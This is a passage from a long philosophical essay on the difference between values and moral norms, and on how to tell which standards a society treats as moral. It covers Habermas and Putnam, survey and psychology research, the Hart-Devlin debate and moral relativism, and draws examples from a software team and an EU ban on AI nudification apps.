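Suppose a company proposes that any firm may turn a free trial into a paid plan without telling the user. If every firm did this, people would pay for things they had not chosen, and firms that stated their prices clearly might lose business to those that hid them. The proposal fails because users would have good reason to object, as would the company's own staff when they used other firms' software. A rule that every developer must love novelty would also fail, since people who prize stability could not accept it. But a studio can pursue novelty as its own aim,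 because doing so demands nothing of others.

Immanuel Kant had proposed a similar test, which a person can carry out alone by asking whether she could will that everyone act on her principle. Habermas thinks this no longer works in societies whose members see the world very differently, because what looks equally good for all to one person may not look that way to others. He thinks people have to test a norm together, each trying to take up the others' points of view.

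Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules people must already accept when they argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and that he later presented (U) as a hypothesis. Seyla Benhabib, an early critic, considered (U) redundant and wanted to base (D) openly on moral premises of respect and reciprocity. Amy Allen objects that Habermas's defence of both principles depends on a theory of modernisation that treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life.

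Habermas's test is also hard to apply in practice, because the people a norm affects can include millions of strangers and people not yet born, so someone has to speak for them. The more the participants have to imagine what others would accept, the closer their discussion comes to the solitary reasoning Habermas wanted to replace. A software team can still learn a lot by asking what each affected person could accept, whether or not (U) has a proof. But if six designers conclude that all their users could accept a rule, their conclusion is an estimate that might change if they talked to some of those users.

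### Putnam's objection

In *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) recalls that Habermas once asked him for a value that was more than a preference but was not a norm. Putnam answered that, other things being equal, a world with several morally permissible ideas of human flourishing is better than a world with only one. Strawson had welcomed the same variety, but he presented it as part of his own picture of human life. Putnam thinks the judgement is correct, even though it imposes no duty on anyone.

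Putnam's main argument concerns words such as "cruel", "kind" and "impertinent", which philosophers call thick ethical concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. He holds that nobody can split such a word into a neutral description and an expression of approval or disapproval. If "cruel" just meant "causing pain" with disapproval added, anyone who disapproved of dentistry would be right to call a careful dentist cruel. To pick out cruel acts, a person has to understand what is bad about them.

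Moral norms often contain value terms, as in the norms that people should avoid cruelty, should not humiliate others, and should normally treat those in distress with kindness. If value judgements held only within a particular way of life, which acts were cruel would depend on that way of life. "Do not be cruel" could still have the form of a universal law, but what it forbade would vary from one way of life to another. Putnam therefore concludes that Habermas cannot have universal norms unless some value judgements also hold beyond a particular way of life.

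Putnam illustrates the problem with the norm "Avoid unchaste behaviour", addressed to someone whose community no longer uses the idea of chastity. They could discuss whether she should acquire the concept or the speaker should give it up. But Putnam points out that this would be a real discussion only if there were something to be right or wrong about. Otherwise, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked of such exchanges, one person says he would feel guilty and the other says he would not. Since Habermas relies on discussion to settle norms, he cannot treat disagreements about values as mere clashes between groups.

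Putnam understands why Habermas wanted to limit universal norms. He reports that Habermas said, "We need some categorical imperatives, but not too many", and thinks Habermas feared that a long list of specific commandments for all humanity could lead to authoritarianism. Strawson had a similar fear about people who try to make their own ideal compulsory. But one can keep the list of duties short without denying that some value judgements are better than others.

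Molina González (2018), in *El valor en la ética del discurso*, identifies a limit to Putnam's argument. Some norms seem to need no thick words. For example, people may only have to know what stealing is to consider "Do not steal". Putnam would have to show that discussing any norm eventually requires thick words.

Stealing is not an ideal example, because calling something theft already implies that the taker had no right to it. "Show the price before asking for card details" is better, because anyone can check whether an app complies. But if a designer complains that the price clutters the screen, a colleague who defends the rule will probably say that leaving the price out misleads people or takes advantage of them. Putnam's argument therefore applies more widely to the reasons behind norms than to their wording.

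### Habermas's reply and Joas's middle position

Gil Martín (2009), in *Finitude as Mark of Excellence*, summarises the exchange that followed. Habermas denied that he had put values beyond the reach of reason. He held that people can deliberate about who they are and how they want to live, and that their values are objective to the extent that they withstand scrutiny and win recognition for good reasons. But their conclusions concern what is best "for us", and Habermas thought Putnam had neglected the difference between such questions and questions of justice.

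Habermas's earlier writing supports part of this defence. In the 1998 text, a year before Putnam first gave his criticism as a talk, Habermas already required participants in a discourse to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language they use. He had therefore made room for debating thick concepts such as "chaste" and "cruel", but this does not remove Putnam's difficulty. If people from different cultures could agree for good reasons on what counts as cruel, at least one value judgement would hold beyond a single way of life. Otherwise, a norm against cruelty would not mean the same thing to all of them.

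Putnam also doubted that even an ideal discussion would always reach the right answer. Honest people who gave everyone an equal chance to speak might still fail to notice that a joke was humiliating. Habermas thought moral rightness consists in what people could agree on under ideal conditions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Justification*, he thought factual claims, unlike moral claims, refer to something independent of how people justify them. He accused Putnam of treating value statements as descriptions. Gil Martín considers this a misreading because Putnam did not believe in special moral objects and held that people can in principle recognise whatever is true in ethics.

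Another possible defence of Habermas weakens the separation between values and moral norms. *Notes on the Debate between Putnam and Habermas* argues that he escapes Putnam's criticism because he implicitly ties moral duty to a value orientation concerned with vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Habermas acknowledged a remnant of the good at the core of the right, though he denied that this blurred the line between them. If he needs that remnant to explain why people have duties at all, his moral norms depend on at least one value.

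In *Values versus Norms* (2001), Hans Joas takes a position between Putnam and Habermas. He describes norms as the restrictive side of morality and values as its attractive side. He agrees with Putnam that people can discuss values reasonably and that norms are only part of ethics. But he agrees with Habermas that the distinction between values and norms should be clear, and denies that it causes the problems Putnam found. According to Joas, the early American pragmatists drew the distinction just as sharply without treating values as merely subjective. He also expects reasonable discussion of values to work differently from discussion of norms.

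The photo-app team illustrates that difference. To explain why novelty matters, the developer might describe a project that changed how she worked. Her colleagues might come to see the appeal, but they would not be at fault if they did not. To explain why the app must disclose its price, she needs reasons that even the designer who dislikes the extra text ought to accept.

The arguments best support Joas's position. Putnam gives good reasons to think that people cannot state or defend many norms without value words. But this does not show that norms are a kind of value, just as needing a number to state a speed limit does not make the limit a number.

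### Which parts of the distinction survive?

The difference between attraction and obligation still holds, and Davide Fassio's *How to Distinguish Norms from Values* helps make it more exact. Fassio uses "values" for qualities such as courage and injustice, not for whatever people treat as important, but much of his analysis applies to both. He examines nine traditional ways of telling norms from values and finds that none is enough alone. He proposes instead that a norm has addressees, conditions for satisfying it, and the role of guiding the addressees to meet those conditions. A tax law, for instance, addresses citizens, who satisfy it by paying. The value of novelty has no particular addressees, and there is no point at which someone has complied with it.

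The contrast between yes-or-no norms and values that come in degrees holds, with some qualifications. Fassio notes that the rule against killing is more important than the rule against crossing the road in the wrong place, but this does not make killing "more forbidden". Norms can therefore differ in importance even though an act either breaks a given norm or does not. Molina González argues that a thing either is or is not valuable for its own sake, and that degrees enter when people compare it with something else. Value priorities are comparisons by definition, so they still come in degrees, which is the part of the contrast that matters most for a software team.

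Blame also follows norms more closely than values. Fassio explains that people blame others for carelessness because some norm requires care. The developer whose payment component leaked card numbers was at fault whether she chose it out of love of novelty or to save time.

Universality is a poor way to tell ideals of life from moral demands. Many of Strawson's moral demands hold only within a group or a relationship, while Putnam's judgement about the variety of ideals is meant to hold for everyone. Coherence is not a reliable test either, because generally sound norms can conflict, as when a promise of confidentiality to a client conflicts with a duty to warn users about a security flaw. Habermas leaves such cases to a separate inquiry into how norms apply to particular situations.

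The same word can name a value or a norm, so vocabulary alone can't separate the two. "Privacy" can mean a quiet, withdrawn life that one person loves and another would find lonely. It can also mean what users demand when they object to a company reading their messages. A team that listed privacy only as a value or only as a norm would miss one of these meanings. It can do better by taking a specific claim, such as "the app must not read private messages", and working out who has to do what and who could rightly complain if they didn't.

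## How can one tell which values a society treats as moral?

A survey of values is not enough to show whether people in a country expect companies to leave their private messages alone. Vauclair (2009), in *Measuring cultural values at the individual-level*, applies Kluckhohn's distinction between what people desire and what they consider desirable to such surveys. In an example she borrows from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, a Christian may want enough money for a decent life and still think it wrong to make wealth a guiding principle. Asking him only how important wealth is to him would miss his disapproval.

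Averaging the answers across a country does not solve the problem. Vauclair describes a study by Ronald Fischer in which people in ten countries rated Schwartz's values as they thought most people in their country of birth would. Fischer compared these ratings with what people had said about themselves. The two sets shared less than 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28. Neither set measures morality directly, since someone may report that most of her compatriots want to be rich without thinking that anyone expects it of them.

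Vauclair suggests asking people how far their society expects them to follow a value, or whether they would feel guilty if they violated it. *What Kinds of Value Motives*, a later study, asked 1,456 people in eight countries both what they valued and what they thought their society expected them to value.

### Asking people which values are moral

For *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* (2007), Schwartz ran a preliminary study to establish which values people typically view as moral. He then used data from 66 societies to examine how widely people apply such values. In some societies, ratings of values such as equality formed a separate group on his map, while in others they were mixed in with moral values that usually concern a person's own circle. Schwartz took a separate group as a sign that people applied equality to outsiders too.

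The breadth of this moral community varied with how egalitarian and democratic a society was, and with how closely its culture bound people to their groups. Schwartz also examined nationally representative samples from 21 countries, and his findings suggest that where the moral community is broad, people understand universalism, but not benevolence, as covering everyone in their society. Two societies can therefore both treat fairness as a moral matter but disagree about who is entitled to it.

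*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) found similar disagreement by asking 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical sums of money. How far people favoured those close to them over strangers varied widely, both between and within countries. Nearly all of this variation reflected different moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationship.

The most detailed figures on which of Schwartz's ten values people treat as moral come from the United States. Jung and Clifford (2024), in *Varieties of Values*, surveyed 863 adults from a nationally representative panel. Each person read six statements, such as "It is important to me to look for adventures and to take risks", and said how much they agreed with each. They then rated how closely each answer was connected to their "fundamental beliefs about right and wrong", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The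 averages below include only people who endorsed the value.

| Value | Average moral rating |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 4.02 |
| Conformity | 4.02 |
| Benevolence | 3.98 |
| Tradition | 3.63 |
| Security | 3.47 |
| Self-direction | 3.46 |
| Hedonism | 3.15 |
| Power | 2.92 |

Achievement and stimulation fell between hedonism and power. Jung and Clifford had predicted roughly this order because they think moral values are the ones that help people cooperate. A colleague who lacks ambition may leave the people around him no worse off, but they may be unable to trust one who has no concern for others.

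These ratings are directly relevant to the claim by Whittle and colleagues that wealth is as valid a value as social justice. One statement about power mentioned having "a lot of money and expensive things", and one about universalism mentioned equal treatment and justice for everyone. Americans who cared about universalism connected it with right and wrong much more closely than those who cared about power connected power with right and wrong. But even power scored close to 3 ("somewhat"), so the survey found differences of degree, with no clear border between moral and non-moral values.

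The wording may have raised some scores. One statement about conformity referred to not doing "anything people would say is wrong", and it would be odd to endorse that and then deny any connection with right and wrong. Jung and Clifford also report two pilot surveys, with 791 and 1,105 respondents, in their *Online Appendix for "Varieties of Values"*. The values ranked similarly in both, but the gap between the highest and lowest was about 2 points in one survey and only 0.8 in the other. They attribute the smaller gap to careless answers.

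Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which values were moral, with a correlation of 0.77 between their ratings. They differed more over political values, with conservatives moralising equality less than liberals did and limited government more. People who rejected a value also tended to see their position as less of a moral matter than people who endorsed it, so two people who disagree about tradition, for example, may not both see it as a moral disagreement.

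### Attitudes that people hold as moral convictions

Jung and Clifford adapted their question from the work of the psychologist Linda Skitka, who studies attitudes to particular issues. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should ask people whether they see an issue as moral, instead of deciding in advance, as many do, that abortion, say, is a moral issue and the economy is not. A typical question is how far a person's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", with answers on a five-point scale.

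The question separates moral conviction from strength of feeling. A designer might care intensely about a typeface but rate it 1 because she sees it as a matter of taste. She might rate hidden charges 5 even if she rarely thinks about them.

Across three studies covering 21 issues, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to consider their position objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and to think it applied everywhere (0.44). Moral conviction also predicts behaviour that strong opinions alone do not explain. Skitka and colleagues report that people with moral convictions are less willing to compromise and better at resisting majority pressure.

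People with strong moral convictions about an issue care less about how a decision on it is made. In one experiment, a group divided a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or opposed the participants' views on abortion, and only some participants had a say in the division. Those with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the decision's fairness only by whether the charity shared their views.

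This measure shows what individuals moralise, but not whether their society agrees. Suppose half the people in a country think abortion is wrong, half think forbidding it is wrong, and everyone answers 5. The average conviction would be as high as possible, but the country would have no agreed moral expectation about abortion. Researchers therefore have to report how many people take each position as well as how strongly they moralise it.

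Which values a society treats as moral can also change. Skitka and colleagues note that attitudes to smoking were once mostly a matter of preference, but that people have increasingly moralised them over the past 50 or 60 years. A software team that relied on an old survey could similarly misjudge whether people now see, for example, location tracking as a moral issue.

### Does permission make the act right?

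People with moral convictions often refuse to let an authority settle the matter. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues had already built a test around a similar idea in the 1970s. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describe its four questions:

- Is the act wrong, and how serious is it?
- Would it still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if someone in authority allowed it?
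- Is it wrong everywhere, or only in some places?
- Why is it wrong?

In the standard version, a researcher tells a child about one pupil who pushes another off a swing and a second who talks in class without being called on. Children usually say pushing would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and they point to the harm. They consider talking out of turn less serious and say it would be fine if the teacher dropped the rule. Researchers have found this pattern in children as young as three and a half, and in adults of many nationalities and religions.

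Turiel's followers went further and concluded that acts involving harm, injustice or violated rights produce the moral pattern everywhere and that other acts do not. Kelly and colleagues describe several studies that challenge the claim about other acts. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States judged it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly treated calling a teacher by his first name as a moral matter. American college students said that disgusting table manners would be wrong even if the rules allowed them, but did not say they were wrong everywhere.

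Kelly and colleagues tested the half of the claim about harm. They had noticed that earlier studies used only the kind of harmful acts that happen in a playground, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online, about 16% from outside the United States, and gave each person two versions of one story. In six of the nine pairs, an authority prohibited the act in one version but not in the other. Participants said whether the act was "OK" and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

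| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing soldiers in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other pairs changed the time or place. Many participants thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Eleven percent accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and seven percent accepted it in the American South. Kelly and colleagues concluded that many people do not treat rules against harm as independent of authority or valid everywhere, and that there was reason to doubt all the main claims based on Turiel's test.

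The figures justify less doubt than that. In four of the six cases in the table, most participants still condemned the act when no authority had prohibited it. The prohibition also added a second wrong, because a sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is disobeying his superiors as well as hurting people. Permission can also change the facts, since elite soldiers may expect harsh training when it is allowed and see it as preparation for capture, but have no reason to expect it when it is banned. The order in which participants read the two versions also affected their answers in most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure why.

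Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The Morality of Harm*, ran a modified version of the study and asked participants to explain their answers. They concluded that people do treat an act as wrong regardless of authority or place when they think it involves injustice or a violation of rights as well as harm. Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, defended the original argument against their criticisms. The revised claim fits everyday cases better than the old one. Surgeons and dentists hurt patients, but people object only if the patient did not agree to the treatment or there was no good reason for it.

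The supposedly harmless acts may also have seemed harmful to the people who condemned them. Royzman (2011) cites earlier research on spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. In that research, perceived harm, broadly defined, was a better predictor than negative feelings of whether participants moralised the acts.

Turiel's questions are still useful if researchers ask people for their reasons and check whether permission changes anything besides the rule. For example, users would have no complaint about a charge they had agreed to, but their agreement would not make the rule against hidden charges a mere convention.

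### What people do, approve of and expect

A rule may depend on what other people think even when no authority backs it. In *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a way to detect such rules. People follow a social norm because of what they believe about others, but someone who accepts a moral rule has a reason to follow it whatever others do.

Bicchieri asks separately what people do, what they personally think people should do, and what they believe others think people should do. She then finds out whether they would act differently if their beliefs about others changed. She does this because a common practice does not prove that there is a norm or that people approve of the practice. Everyone may carry an umbrella when it rains, but each person would do so regardless of what others did. Vauclair cites a study by Anat Bardi and Schwartz in which the more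 common a behaviour was, the less closely it matched people's own values.

Suppose a company with 100 employees wants to know whether its staff have agreed that people should answer work messages late at night. An anonymous survey produces these results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you answer work messages after 10 p.m.? | 80 do, 20 do not |
| Do you think colleagues should send and answer them? | 30 approve, 70 object |
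| Do you think most of your colleagues approve? | 85 say yes, 15 say no |

Only 30 people approve of the practice, but a manager who looked only at the message log would wrongly conclude that the staff accept it, and most of the staff would agree with her. Most of those who object see colleagues replying at 11 p.m., take this as approval, and reply too, which helps to mislead the rest. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

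The company then asks the 80 people who answer late messages whether they would continue if they knew that most of their colleagues objected. Fifty-two of them privately object to the practice, and 45 of those say they would stop, which would leave only 35 people answering late messages. The practice is a social norm, because mistaken expectations can put pressure on people, but there is no agreement behind it.

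The survey also doesn't show whether the 70 object on moral grounds. Some may just find the messages annoying. The company could use Turiel's question and ask whether the messages would be acceptable if the director officially allowed them. If 50 of the 70 said yes, and 20 said it would still be wrong to take up people's evenings, half the staff would dislike the practice without considering it immoral. The company would have a good reason to change its habits, but it could not claim that its staff share a moral norm against late messages.

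What people say they would do is an imperfect test of which values they treat as moral. Someone may sincerely think tax evasion is wrong and still start cheating if everyone else does, because she is tired of paying for them. Her moral judgement may stay the same even though her conduct depends on what other people do.

### A misperceived norm in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this kind of mistake outside the office. They studied 500 young married men in Riyadh, at a time when few Saudi women had jobs and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63% of the others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters of them guessed too low.

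The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who heard the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who did not. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was too small to be sure of.

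Correcting the men's beliefs about each other was therefore enough to change what some of them did. The men may still have had moral views about women's work, and a man can think that women should be allowed to work but prefer his own wife to stay at home. But an observer who inferred these men's moral views from how few women worked would have been badly wrong.

The men in the study were young, married and living in the capital, so their views may not match those of older Saudis. This matters when judging whether a norm is "societally-agreed", because one generation can stop supporting a norm that another still enforces.

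### How norms differ and change

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of such norms, covering 90 societies. Its 25,422 participants judged how appropriate the behaviour was in 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The situation matters because people who accept laughing at a party may object to it at a funeral.

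Societies that put more weight on care and liberty, and less on purity, generally had more permissive norms, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar. But they were stricter about behaviour that could have bad consequences for others in a particular situation.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with data from about twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter against the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, a difference that a single scale from strict to relaxed would not show.

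Many of these norms concern manners, and the ratings alone do not show which ones people consider moral. The link with care, liberty and purity suggests that moral priorities influence even minor rules of conduct. To find out whether people in a society consider laughing at a funeral cruel or merely rude, researchers would still have to ask them why they object and whether the mourners' permission would make it acceptable.

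### What a law can show about moral agreement

Laws are some evidence of what people in a society expect, and they can be easier to find than good surveys. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply to AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images (European Commission, December 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that took effect on 27 July (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

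EU legislation of this kind normally needs the support of both the European Parliament and most member governments. Politicians from many countries and parties therefore had to support the amendment and expect voters to tolerate it. This makes the ban better evidence of a shared expectation than one company's terms of use would be. The evidence is still indirect, because the politicians may have agreed for different reasons, such as dignity, privacy or the protection of children, and they voted on a package with other measures in it.

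The date on which a law takes effect is weak evidence of when people came to hold a moral view. If a man made a fake nude image of a colleague on 1 December, before a ban took effect, she could object that he had humiliated her and used her body without her consent. She could object in the same way if he made it two days later, under the ban, because in Turiel's terms the wrong does not depend on the ban.

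The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators also have to consider whether companies and regulators are ready to carry out a rule, so the delay does not show that Europeans consider harm from those systems morally acceptable until then.

Some laws begin for reasons other than morality. Skitka and colleagues note that abortion services were once unrestricted by law and openly marketed in the United States. The first restrictions grew out of concerns about medical licensing and doctors' wish to limit competition from midwives and homeopaths. It would therefore be a mistake to read those early laws as a record of moral opinion about abortion, although many Americans later came to see the issue in strongly moral terms.

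A law can also fail to persuade people who already have moral convictions. Skitka and her colleagues studied how people reacted when the US Supreme Court upheld states' right to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide was a better predictor of whether they accepted the decision as fair than their earlier opinion of the Court was. In an experiment, participants read about a legal decision and then had to return a questionnaire and a borrowed pen. They were more likely to keep the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.

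In everyday life, people also disapprove of some legal acts and accept some illegal ones. In most places it is legal to break a promise to visit a sick friend, but people will blame someone who does it without a good reason. Many drivers exceed the speed limit slightly and think no worse of others who do the same. Legislators may choose not to make such promises legally binding because enforcing them would be intrusive, and they may keep a strict speed limit because police need a definite number.

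To judge whether a law reflects a moral value, a software team can ask what people would say if legislators repealed it. If the EU dropped a rule about the format of a technical document, few people would think companies still owed it to them to use the old format. If it dropped the ban on nudification apps, a woman whose colleague used one on her photograph would still say he had wronged her, and the team could ask members of the public whether they agreed.

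## Does a society's agreement make a moral standard right?

Suppose the team did ask the public, and most people said that a man who makes a fake nude image of a colleague has done nothing wrong. The team would know what the public accepts, but the colleague would have no reason to withdraw her complaint. The phrase "societally-agreed moral expectations" can describe the standards a society endorses, or it can imply that those standards are right because the society endorses them.

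### Two senses of "morality"

Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish a descriptive sense of "morality" from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. Philosophers disagree about the conditions, and some doubt that any code would meet them.

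Gert and Gert compare two ways of thinking about morality with two ways of thinking about food. People treat some indigestible things as food and refuse many that would nourish them, so the things they actually eat have little in common. We can still ask what they would count as food if they were rational and fully informed. Similarly, an anthropologist might record that a society ranks loyalty above avoiding harm, so its members see nothing immoral in hurting innocent outsiders for the group's sake. That is the society's morality in the descriptive sense. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who thought preventing harm mattered most, criticised every actual morality that ranked loyalty or purity above it.

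According to Gert and Gert, it is possible that no society, group or individual has ever endorsed morality in the normative sense. Still, the codes that societies do endorse overlap with it a great deal, which makes the two easy to confuse. For example, nobody thinks it is justified to cheat or injure someone just to pay for a holiday, and any plausible normative code would forbid it too. The difference matters when a society endorses something it has no good reason to endorse.

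### Hart and Devlin on enforcing a shared morality

A famous British dispute concerned this difference. In 1957 a government committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, arguing that some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin attacked that principle in his lecture *Morals and the Criminal Law*, and H. L. A. Hart answered him in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). *HUL 360*, a set of course readings (Burra, 2018), reprints the lecture and part of Hart's reply.

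Devlin points out that under the law of his time, a killer could not defend himself by showing that his victim had asked to die. He argues that if the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, people could waive its protection. He concludes that the law also enforces moral principles, such as the sanctity of life, that society requires everyone to observe.

Devlin then argues more generally that shared ideas about how to live hold a society together, so a society may use the law to defend its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to defend its government. In his view, the ideas do not have to be correct, and lawmakers have to find out "not the true belief but the common belief". England adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but Devlin says that monogamy binds non-Christians too because it is "built into the house in which we live". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia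 of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he accepted that a society built around polygamy could enforce the opposite rule.

Devlin identifies the common belief by asking what twelve people, drawn at random for a jury, could be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion, not by counting how many people hold a view. Even then, he thought the law should punish only what people find intolerable and should respect privacy as far as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took homosexual acts to be immoral by his society's standards, but did not think people felt strongly enough to make private, consensual acts intolerable. This contradicts many writers' assumption that he wanted to keep homosexuality criminal.

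Hart replies that the rule about consent might instead exist to protect people from themselves. He also finds no evidence that private sexual conduct threatens a society's existence, and gives the idea no more respect than the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspects that Devlin has confused the plausible claim that every society needs some shared morality with the absurd claim that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. If the second claim were true, any moral change would destroy the society.

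In a later footnote, Devlin denies making the second claim. He says that a game cannot exist without rules but can survive a change in some of them. He holds only that immorality, like subversion, can threaten a society. This is a fair answer, but it weakens his case, because if some moral changes are harmless, someone who wants to punish a particular act has to show that tolerating it would do damage.

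Hart's most important objection is that whether a society may enforce its positive morality (the morality it actually accepts) is a question of critical morality, because it asks what is justified. He revived both terms from the nineteenth-century utilitarians. Some societies have condemned association between white and black people as immoral and punished it by law. Most people there may have thought the punishment was justified, but their agreement does not settle whether it was.

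Hart then points out that Devlin does not base his main principle, that a society may take whatever steps it needs to survive, on common belief. Devlin offers it as something any reasonable person could accept, so he too is doing critical morality, and others can test the principle. Hart suggests that if a society were mainly devoted to persecuting a minority, its disintegration might be better than its survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of apartheid South Africa, a system that disintegrated and nobody has a duty to restore. It also notes that Devlin treats privacy and liberty as limits on the law without asking whether his twelve jurors care about either. If they would happily have the police investigate adultery, his test gives him no reason to object.

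People can reject Devlin's test and still think the law should enforce morality. *The Hart/Devlin Debate* separates "critical" legal moralism from the "social" kind that Devlin defended. For example, the legal philosopher Michael Moore believes that wrongdoing is a reason for punishment, but thinks homosexuality should be legal because he sees nothing wrong with it. His argument doesn't depend on how much disapproval people can tolerate.

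### The reformer who has to be wrong

Devlin wrote that "a rebel may be rational in thinking that he is right", although society cannot leave him free to rebel. The view that agreement *makes* a standard right denies that the rebel can be rational in thinking this. If "wrong" means "contrary to what this society agrees", a woman who calls slavery wrong in a country where nearly everyone accepts it is saying something false, and an opinion poll would be enough to prove it.

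Suppose she persuades people until most of them agree with her. On this view, her statement has become true, even though slavery itself has not changed. The statement was false while she was persuading them, and the slaves had no moral complaint until enough other people decided they had one. Her arguments about suffering and stolen labour were also irrelevant, because only majority agreement could make slavery wrong.

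A defender of the view can reply that a society agrees on principles as well as on particular judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that, on this version of the view, people can be mistaken about what their own fundamental standards imply. The woman might show her neighbours that their belief in liberty already condemns slavery. Strawson described this kind of criticism from within, and many reformers have used it, including some who argued against slavery in the United States before the Civil War. But it does not help someone whose society holds, as a fundamental standard, that some people are born to serve.

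It is also unclear whose agreement counts. A woman may belong to a church and a nation with opposing standards on abortion. If agreement made a standard right, abortion would be both wrong and not wrong for her. Letting the nation overrule the church would itself be a moral decision. The same problem affects the claim that a slave-owning society "agreed" on slavery, because the slaves were members of that society and nobody had asked for their agreement.

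Agreement does not make a moral standard right, even when it is broad or has lasted for centuries. Footbinding, which deliberately crippled young girls, continued in China for about a thousand years. Before the eighteenth century, Europeans practised extreme forms of public torture and execution. A relativist could object that calling these practices wrong assumes a standard beyond agreement, which is the point in dispute. But most people are more confident that crippling a child is wrong than they are of any theory about what "wrong" means, so it would be strange for them to give up that belief to keep a theory.

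### What relativists can say

Relativists have better arguments than the simple view suggests. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) defines meta-ethical relativism as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. He distinguishes this from normative relativism, which holds that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. The first does not imply the second, because if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them.

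Relativism became influential partly as a protest against European arrogance. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. Many anthropologists have since disagreed, but the warning against mistaking local habits for universal truths is still sound.

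Jesse Prinz gives a psychological argument in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* (2011). Scientists can often resolve a disagreement by finding and correcting its cause, such as poor instruments or too few observations, but there is no recognised test for settling moral disagreements. Prinz thinks this is because values are emotional attitudes. Parents threaten, comfort and ignore their children long before the children can reason, and this teaches the children to feel bad about certain acts. Reasoning can later extend those feelings to new cases. Someone may, for example, give up his prejudice against gay people once he sees how it resembles other forms of discrimination, but only if he already dislikes bigotry.

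According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prinz ties the truth of a moral judgement to the sentiments of the person who makes it, so a reformer who opposes slavery can speak truly even if nobody agrees with her. Unfortunately, a slaveholder who approves of slavery also speaks truly. On this theory, their apparent disagreement is like that between two people in different cities, one of whom says that the sun is shining while the other says that it is not.

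Prinz answers the charge that relativists cannot criticise Hitler by pointing out that Hitler relied partly on false beliefs, such as scientific racism. On his view, Hitler's values themselves were pernicious, not false. Prinz also thinks that values can improve without becoming truer, for example by becoming more consistent or by making a society more stable. Relativists can use these standards to judge reforms, but a caste society might be both consistent and stable. To prefer a less stable society in which nobody is born into servitude, Prinz would have to appeal to some further value, and his theory gives that value no more authority than the ones that support caste. He can oppose the caste society and try to change it, but he cannot say that its defenders are morally mistaken regardless of what anyone feels.

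Gilbert Harman comes closer to saying that agreement creates morality. He argues that telling someone she ought to do something implies that she has reasons that could motivate her. People usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave, so these judgements apply only to those who have joined the agreement. This explains why it can seem pointless to tell a person what she ought to do when she shares none of the speaker's commitments. However, many philosophers think that a duty can apply to someone who has no motive to fulfil it. If they are wrong, a cruel person with no motive to stop has no duty to do so.

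Harman's agreements also raise the problem of power that Strawson saw in moral demands, since the weak may accept terms out of prudence and still deny that those terms bind them morally. The encyclopedia adds the more basic question of why people should keep their agreements. If the answer is that they agreed to keep them, the same question applies to that agreement.

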